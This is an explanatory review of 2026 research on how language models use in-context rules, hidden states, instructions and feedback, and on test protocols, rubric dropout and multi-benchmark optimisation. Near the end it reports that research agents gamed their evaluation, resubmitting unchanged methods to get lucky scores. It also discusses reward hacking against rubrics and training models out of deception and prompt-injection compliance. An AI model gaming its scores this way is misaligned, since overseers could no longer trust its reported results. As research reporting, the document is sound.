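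The wording of a supplied rule also affects the result. With rules that required any one of several conditions, Mistral-Small-24B scored 64% when the rule was a list of allowed values, 97% when it was a set of inequalities, and 100% when the model reasoned before answering. A developer who tried only the first format could conclude that the model cannot apply the rule.

A supplied rule also has to be right, because the models tended to follow it over the examples. When Liu and colleagues gave Mistral the correct conditions for these rules and asked for the final rule, its answer was always right. When they added one wrong value to each condition, its answer was right only 16% of the time. Adding a value to a condition that already allows two of the three makes every item meet it, so the altered rule would usually label every item positive, even though half the examples were negative.

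Asking the models to reason step by step or to criticise and revise their rules did not reliably improve the rules, but training did. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state rules, the share it got right on new cases rose from zero to 96%. But the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than chance, even though it could now state the rules. It may have lost the habit of answering such questions rather than the ability to use the rule. Training on both tasks together gave 97% for stating rules and 98% for predicting, with similar results on two kinds of rule left out of the training.

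### When reward doesn't teach the hidden state

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the examples came with correct answers, but an agent that learns from reward often gets only one number at the end of a long series of actions. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether that one number is enough to teach an agent to track a hidden state. The agents were small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward.

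Each task was an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the state was whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. The agent chose about half the symbols, and the environment drew the rest at random. The agent saw every symbol, so it had enough information to work out the state, but it earned reward only if the final count was even.

Allchin measured each agent's reward as a share of the best possible reward and used a probe to look for the state in its activations. The probe's score is (a − m)/(1 − m), where a is its accuracy and m is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. Allchin called a score below 0.5 a perception gap, meaning that the agent had not learned the state well enough. An agent with a higher score that earned less than 85% of the best possible reward had a planning gap. The network was large enough to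 represent the state, since the same kind of network could do so when it was given the correct states in training.

The results for 153 new automata depended strongly on whether the automaton ever loses information about its earlier state. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence.

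| Kind of automaton | Number | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

One possible explanation is that the reward carries almost no information about early choices. In parity, a single random symbol makes the final count equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent chose before. If the agent's later choices ignore the count, an early choice affects the result only when the agent controls every later step. If the agent controls each step with probability one half, the chance of this is 0.5ˢ for s later steps, or about one in a thousand for ten. Tracking the count would solve this, but it raises the reward only once the agent also acts on the count. Allchin offers this as a candidate mechanism, not as proof that learning is impossible.

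Low reward doesn't show whether an agent fails to represent the state or represents it but doesn't use it well. An agent trained to recognise the ending 1000 earned 41% of the best possible reward, although the probe read the state well. Another, trained on a task based on product barcodes, earned 18%, and the probe did no better than always naming the most common state. The first agent needs to choose better actions using the state it already represents, while the second needs feedback that reveals more about the state. Allchin tested such feedback on a five-state counter that agents learned poorly from reward alone, adding an observation that revealed the state on 10% of steps. The agents then earned 90% of the best possible reward, and 93% when they also had to predict that observation.

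Agents rarely earned high reward without the state. Only two of the 106 agents with perception gaps earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that agents often succeed by shortcuts, at least on such tasks. A preliminary version with language models produced no case of high reward without the state.

### What a successful probe shows

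A probe that reads a property from a model's activations shows that the information is there in a form a classifier can extract, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Allchin did this on a task about recognising the ending 101, where agents had planning gaps. Editing the part of the activations that the probe read produced the expected change of action in 4–47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4–7% for edits in a random direction. In two of the five runs the edit did no better than a random one, while in the other three the information the probe read seemed to have some influence on the action.

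*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) extended Brunswik's lens model to the inside of a language model. The language model first encodes the cues in a text, then turns that representation into an answer. Laubrock had models judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. He tested six base models, which have learned only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which developers have refined into assistants.

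The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that an AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a human text. The figures for probes and answers are converted from the sensitivity measure that Laubrock reports.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Classifier using word frequencies | Answers of the six post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper segments | 0.97 | At least 0.99 | 0.24–0.52 |
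| Textbook summaries | Above 0.99 | At least 0.99 | 0.36–0.68 |

An AUC well below 0.5 means the answers put the texts in the wrong order. A general bias towards answering "human" can't cause this, because it would move every text's score in the same direction. Most post-trained models treated long words and nouns in the chat messages as signs of AI writing, although the AI-written messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

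These results don't show that the models had the answer and failed to give it. Word frequencies alone separated the texts as well as the probes did, and a probe on the model's unprocessed input reached 0.85 on the chats. The probes were also trained on labelled texts from the same collection, while the models had to answer without labels. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspapers to the chats, they put the texts in the wrong order too. The activations contained useful cues, but no single signal for AI writing that worked everywhere.

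Exchanging activations between two versions of a model gives better evidence about whether the model uses the criterion. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had an AUC of 0.62, which fell to 0.49 after the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, Laubrock replaced the later version's activations for the words of the text with those of the base version, and the AUC stayed near chance. Replacing the activations for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.61. At that depth, the versions differed in how they processed the question, not in how they represented the text. In earlier layers of Apertus, the representation of the text also contributed to the difference.

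Post-training can also repair this step. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not follow it until after post-training. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to another model's training data, the model's answers about authorship improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but reversed on the chats. The model had learned from the new labels to use cues that are valid in news but misleading in chats, so this kind of training needs examples from every type of text the model will judge.

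Information can also be present at one point in a prompt and missing where the model needs it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words in a hidden grid and gave models a long walk through it, a sequence in which each word was next to the previous one in the grid. As the walk went on, the models' representations of the words came to match the grid. The models usually continued the walk correctly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting symbols came before the answer.

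The researchers then tested whether models could use the grid for another task. They gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it, and asked about a new word. On a four-by-four grid, open models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule when given the grid explicitly. The representations of the words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. This suggests that part of the problem was carrying the information forward from the walk to the examples, and a simple remedy is to state the structure explicitly.

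GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in text before answering, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when they were given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at working out the grid for themselves.

### When a prior outweighs the instructions

A model can have a clear definition and still answer according to its own idea of the concept. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on six collections of texts labelled for toxicity. Adding instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. Errors made with high confidence were especially persistent.

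We would expect this if a model treats a definition as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a definition counts five to one against calling a text toxic. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 70% sure the text was toxic drops to 32% and changes its answer, while one that was 95% sure drops to 79% and repeats its error. But a definition is meant to settle what "toxic" means for the task, so a model shouldn't weigh it against its own idea of the word.

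Persistent errors don't prove that a prior caused them, since some labels may be wrong and some texts ambiguous. Casanova and colleagues provide more specific evidence that models did better when their own concept of toxicity was closer to the definition they had to apply, with a partial correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between collections. Higher scores on three common measures of whether a model had memorised the texts were not associated with better performance.

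A direct test would change a cue that the prior favours without changing the correct answer. If the definition of toxicity covers only attacks on people, for example, a developer could add a swear word that attacks nobody to a friendly message. If the model calls the message toxic only with the swear word, but applies the definition correctly to messages without swearing, the swear word is overriding the definition.

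Models can also give instructions too much weight. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If a model uses this share as its prior, the log-odds of its answer should rise between the two prompts by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase came from post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general, and the size of the increase depended on the wording. In some LatentGym games, describing the hidden pattern in full also made models perform worse, because they followed the description even where it conflicted with the game's rules.

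Stronger wording is therefore a risky way to correct a model's prior. Casanova and colleagues found that a definition that doesn't match the task also changes models' answers, without lowering the models' reported confidence. The researchers recommend choosing a model whose own concept is close to the intended definition. A developer can ask each candidate model to define the concept before showing it the instructions, then test the one with the closest definition on labelled cases.

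## Which training and testing methods narrow the gap?

Developers who try any of these remedies need a test that can show whether it worked. Suppose they have trained a model on a judge's feedback and want to know whether it can now predict which of two science explanations readers will understand better. Each step of the protocol below prevents a particular false conclusion.

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
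|---|---|
| 1. Before training, write down the target measure, the test items and the smallest gain that would matter. | Training worked, when the developers picked the one measure that happened to rise. |
| 2. Record the model's predictions before it sees any feedback on those items. | The model knew the rule, when it only explained results it had already seen. |
| 3. Include cue-conflict items and report them separately. | The model judges understanding, when it judges length. |
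| 4. Keep a sealed set and open it once, after making every choice. | The gain carries over to new cases, when the developers selected for luck on old ones. |
| 5. Have a second scorer mark the same answers, and measure the target directly on a sample. | Quality rose, when the model learned the first judge's errors. |
| 6. Run the same test on a model that received no feedback. | Feedback taught the model something, when it could already do the task. |
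| 7. Run the same test on a predictor that uses only the cue. | The model learned more than the cue, when the cue explains its whole score. |
| 8. Repeat the training, and report uncertainty by item and by run. | The method beats its rival, when it had easier items or one lucky run. |

### Running the test

Reporting whichever measure improved can make a chance result look like a real gain. Suppose training changed none of five independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The probability that at least one will show a gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

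Predictions are more useful as probabilities than as choices alone. Suppose two models each pick the right explanation in 70% of pairs, but one always assigns its pick a probability of 70% and the other 99%. The average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.21 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. Always assigning 50% would give 0.25, so the second model's probabilities are less accurate than that, even though it picks the right explanation as often as the first.

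Cue-conflict pairs are often rare, so developers usually have to construct them, for example by padding a weak explanation and trimming a good one. Some should come from real texts, because a model may recognise artificial padding. Reporting accuracy separately for agreeing and conflict pairs lets developers estimate accuracy for other mixtures of the two. A model that gets 95% of agreeing pairs and 60% of conflict pairs right will score 91.5% when 10% of pairs conflict and 79% when 45% do, provided the pairs are otherwise similar.

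Developers can rely on a sealed test set only once, because any change they make in response to the result makes the set part of the feedback. They can divide the set in advance and open a new portion for each major version, but each portion is smaller and so gives a less precise result.

A second judge detects only the errors it doesn't share with the first. If the first judge gives undeserved credit to 30 of 100 answers, and the second makes the same mistake on 24 of those 30, the second reveals only six of the errors. Marking more answers won't raise that proportion. Using a model from another company may help, but a stronger judge isn't enough by itself, since the weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made the same kinds of mistakes. The protocol therefore also needs a sample of real readers.

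The two comparison predictors test different explanations for the trained model's score. One is a model without feedback, which in the gene experiments by Wainrib and colleagues already found about 70% as many hits as a model with feedback. The other uses only length, and its score shows how much of the trained model's score could come from that cue alone.

Testing more items can't remove the variation between training runs. If σ²_run is the variance between runs, σ²_item the variance between items, and σ²_rest whatever remains, the average accuracy over R runs and n items has variance

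σ²_run/R + σ²_item/n + σ²_rest/(Rn)

If the three variances are 25, 1,400 and 700 in squared percentage points, which is realistic for a model that is right about 70% of the time and whose runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, one run on 1,000 items has a standard error of 5.2 points. A developer who ignored the variation between runs would report 1.4 points instead. Using 10,000 items lowers the actual standard error only to 5.0 points, while five runs on the original 1,000 items lower it to 2.6.

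### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same features throughout training. Once a model learns an easy way to satisfy a criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to count as "well organised", each later step can reinforce the habit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The training method compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so it scores all 16 with the same reduced rubric.

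The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to questions from outside the training data. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these tests.

Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the training judge rose to 72%. Its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table gives averages over steps 400–600, after this decline had begun. Each cell lists the results with no dropout, 30% dropout and 50% dropout.

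| Questions and model size | Stronger judge's score (%) | Gap between the judges (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 40.3, 38.7, 38.4 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 46.9, 43.2, 44.4 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 50.0, 50.7, 52.5 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 | 37.2, 29.9, 29.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 | 46.6, 40.1, 43.2 |
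| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 | 48.1, 45.2, 43.9 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar (67.5% and 69.8%). A developer who could occasionally run the stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by continuing to train with dropout. Because that judge would have helped select the model, the final test would need a different scorer.

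The gains in medicine are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. Compared with the run without dropout, the first scored three points higher, at 26.2%, and the second slightly lower, at 23.1%. The larger gains on science questions are more convincing, although nobody has measured how much those runs vary.

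A short calculation suggests why dropout might help. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by six points on a single criterion, and another beats it by one point on each of six criteria. If dropout keeps each criterion with probability one half, both answers have an expected lead of three points. But the first answer's lead is either six or zero, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.2. So a trick that satisfies one valuable criterion earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as motivation and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

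Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates, because one copy can remain when another is dropped. With three copies and 50% dropout, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

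Removing too much of the rubric lowers performance. The largest medical model scored 27.7% with 60% dropout, compared with 28.2% without dropout. Giving more weight instead to the criteria that best separated the answers led to an even lower score of 27.0%. Dropout also can't make up for criteria missing from the full rubric, because every reduced rubric lacks them too.

### Learning to use feedback

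Dropout makes a flawed reward harder to exploit. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) instead describes training models to draw better conclusions from accurate feedback. A model acts as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user chose. The 624 possible users differ in their preferences for departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

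After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback on them, to measure prediction separately from success in the conversation. Most models without special training, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, improved little after the first round. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve them either, so a lack of feedback was not the main problem.

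The researchers also wrote a program that makes the best possible use of the evidence. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. If the user picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, the program rules out every user who would have picked the cheap one. Its recommendations are often wrong at first and improve as it sees more choices.

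Qiu and colleagues then trained three open models to imitate either the Bayesian program, which made mistakes early on, or a teacher that knew each user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. Both kinds of training helped, and the models kept improving from round to round, but imitating the Bayesian program consistently gave higher accuracy on new flights. Models trained this way agreed with the program about 80% of the time.

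Despite its mistakes, the Bayesian program is a better teacher than one that is always right. In the first round nobody can know what a new user wants, so the perfect teacher's answers look random to the student. Over enough users those answers would average out to the best guess, but with only ten conversations per user, the Bayesian program's guesses are probably a cleaner signal because they depend only on evidence the student can see.

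When asked to rate the user's preferences on a scale, the trained models also gave ratings that led to more accurate recommendations than the untrained models' ratings did. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the models made directly. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for artificial rules, where the models' direct predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the rules they stated. Whether asking models to state what they have inferred improves or worsens predictions therefore depends on the task.

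The skill carried over to other versions of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to a web-shopping task with real products, which is good evidence that the models learned more than facts about flights. However, all these tasks involve a user with preferences to infer and a set of options to choose from. A model trained this way could still misread a user whose preferences change halfway through, or one who always clicks the first option.

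### Predicting a score before receiving it

Another approach is to make prediction part of the loop. In *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a model designs molecules with five desired properties. Before a program evaluates each molecule, the model has to predict the results. Its reward for a candidate is

(1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error)

where α sets how much prediction counts. Each method could evaluate 3,000 molecules, and the researchers ran each one five times. The table gives the average score of the best molecule found, without the reinforcement learning.

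| Model and way of working | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one proposal at a time | 3.966 | 3.935 |
| Qwen3-8B, one proposal at a time | 4.088 | 4.150 |
| Qwen3-8B, with tools and several rounds of revision | 4.071 | 4.329 |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Training with the combined reward raised the result from 4.329 to 4.385, which is within that variation. Most of the measurable benefit therefore came from asking the model for predictions while it revised its designs, which required no training.

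The prediction error fell during the search, but this doesn't show that the model became better at predicting unseen molecules. The model predicts only molecules it has proposed itself, and its later proposals may be easier to predict if they resemble one another. The reward can also favor predictable molecules over higher-scoring ones. With α = 0.5, and scores and errors between 0 and 1, a molecule that scores 0.6 with no prediction error earns 0.8, while one that scores 0.8 with an error of 0.5 earns 0.65.

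The researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the model for predictions on a fixed set of molecules from another source at several stages of training, without showing it the results. If the error fell on that set too, the model would have learned something general about the evaluator.

Li and colleagues also used the method to pack circles into a square and to search for number sets and matrices. It beat a version without prediction each time. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the score rose from 30.0 to 43.6. These results show that the method helps several kinds of search, but they don't show that it improves prediction.

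### Training with changing criteria

In most training data the same item always has the same label, so a model can succeed by learning one fixed criterion. *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the criterion, and with it the label, for models that read both images and text. A scratched product, for example, counts as defective under a strict standard and acceptable under a lenient one. The model has to work out from three labelled pictures which standard applies to a fourth.

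The benchmark presents each fourth picture twice with the same three examples, changing only the label of the borderline one. When the correct answer depends on the standard, a model that ignores the examples can be right in at most one version. The benchmark counts such an item as correct only if the model gets both versions right, so random guessing would score 25% and always giving the same answer would score 0%.

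Most untrained models scored below 20%, worse than guessing, because they tended to give the same answer under both standards. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on paired examples from one field at a time, holding out some kinds of product, body part or behaviour for the tests. The table shows the share of these standard-dependent items that each copy got right under both standards.

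| Trained on | Industrial products | Medical scans | Surveillance video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Industrial products | 68.3% | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Medical scans | 64.7% | 83.1% | 3.3% |
| Surveillance video | 46.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |

Training on products helped greatly with medical scans, which look nothing like them, and training on scans helped greatly with products. So the model must have learned something about using examples to set a standard. But the benefit of varied training didn't extend to every new kind of input. After training on still images, the model performed below chance on video.

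The researchers also tested the models with a third, intermediate standard that had not appeared in training. The product-trained model got 55.6% of the standard-dependent products right, and the scan-trained model got 64.0% of the scans right. These scores are lower than before, but a model now had to be right under all three standards, and guessing would score only 12.5%.

Training a model to be more flexible can make it too ready to change its answer. For this reason, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on products whose label is the same under both standards fell from 83.0% before training to 69.2% afterwards. The protocol therefore needs ordinary items as well as conflict items, or a model that reacts to every change in the examples will look better than it is.

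Some models can also gain this flexibility from examples, without training. Showing GPT-4o more examples raised its score on standard-dependent products from 29.7% to 59.3%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 13.8% to 18.1%. Models newer than these may need less training to follow a changed standard.

### Optimising against several benchmarks

Developers can also vary the tests that guide the optimisation. The Anthropic report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could see the scores but not the test questions.

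For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined these values with a geometric mean, which multiplies k values and takes the kth root, so a method has to help on every benchmark to score well. For example, a method that closes 90% of the distance on one benchmark and none of it on two others has an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero.

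Chen and colleagues report that optimising against a single benchmark produced a result that did not generalise. The commentary *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* gives figures from the report's appendix. Agents that optimised only against Open Prompt Injection, a test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed −11.9%, meaning the trained model was worse than the original, and 2.0%. The agents had not seen the test questions, so memorisation can't explain the difference. These figures cover one method for one behaviour and don't show how often optimising against a single benchmark would fail in this way.

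When the agents optimised against several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the original model on a further benchmark that they had never optimised against. This is strong evidence that the methods improve on the original model, since ten successes in ten would happen by luck only once in 1,024 times if each had an even chance. It is weaker evidence of how large the improvement is. On the benchmarks used for optimisation, the top methods closed between 26% of the distance (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking), but each of these figures was the highest of many noisy scores.

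Chen and colleagues kept track of which tests had influenced their choices. They used the further benchmark to choose among the leading methods before trying them on larger models, so it was no longer a held-out test for that choice. Their final check was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the original models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

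To prevent later changes to fit the results, each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the software permanently stored that description. Even so, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which directly exploits the selection effect.

Using several benchmarks protects against the quirks of any one, but not against a flaw they all share. If every benchmark for deception used short questions with obvious lies, a model could improve on all of them and still deceive people in subtler ways. The Petri results make this less likely here, although Petri also measures behaviour automatically and in simulated situations.

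### Giving the optimiser more feedback at once

In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) tested whether more feedback in each update improves generalisation. A language model rewrote a prompt and the code for extracting answers, seeing the results of one, three or five examples before each revision. Every setup had the same number of revisions, so the model received five times as much feedback in total with five examples as with one.

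The table gives accuracy on held-out questions from eight difficult reasoning tasks, averaged over three trials.

| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 18.3% | 6.3% | 19.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 14.9% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| Cause and effect | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Ambiguous sentences | 53.7% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
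| Logical expressions | 17.7% | 23.8% | 15.4% |
| Film recommendations | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Board-game rules | 34.1% | 27.8% | 27.6% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples on only one task, cause and effect. Average accuracy across all eight tasks was 37%, 32% and 36%. Larger batches often helped early in the optimisation, but progress could then stall. With three trials per setting and standard errors of up to 15 points, the table can't establish the best batch size for most tasks, but it shows no sign that more examples steadily help.

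In ordinary machine learning, averaging over more examples cancels some of the noise in each numerical update. A language model given five results doesn't average them this way, and may write a separate instruction for each one or use only the most striking.

Nie and colleagues also tried 18 combinations of settings, including batch size, for improving an agent that works in a computer terminal. They tested each combination on 15 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The agent solved 12 of the first benchmark's tasks with the combination that worked best there. With the same combination, it solved only four of the second benchmark's tasks, compared with six using the best combination for that benchmark.

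The researchers conclude that performance is sensitive to these settings, but luck could account for much of the variation. The 18 scores on the first benchmark average 53%. If every combination of settings had a true success rate of 53% and their errors were independent, the highest of the 18 scores would average about 77%, close to the observed 80%.
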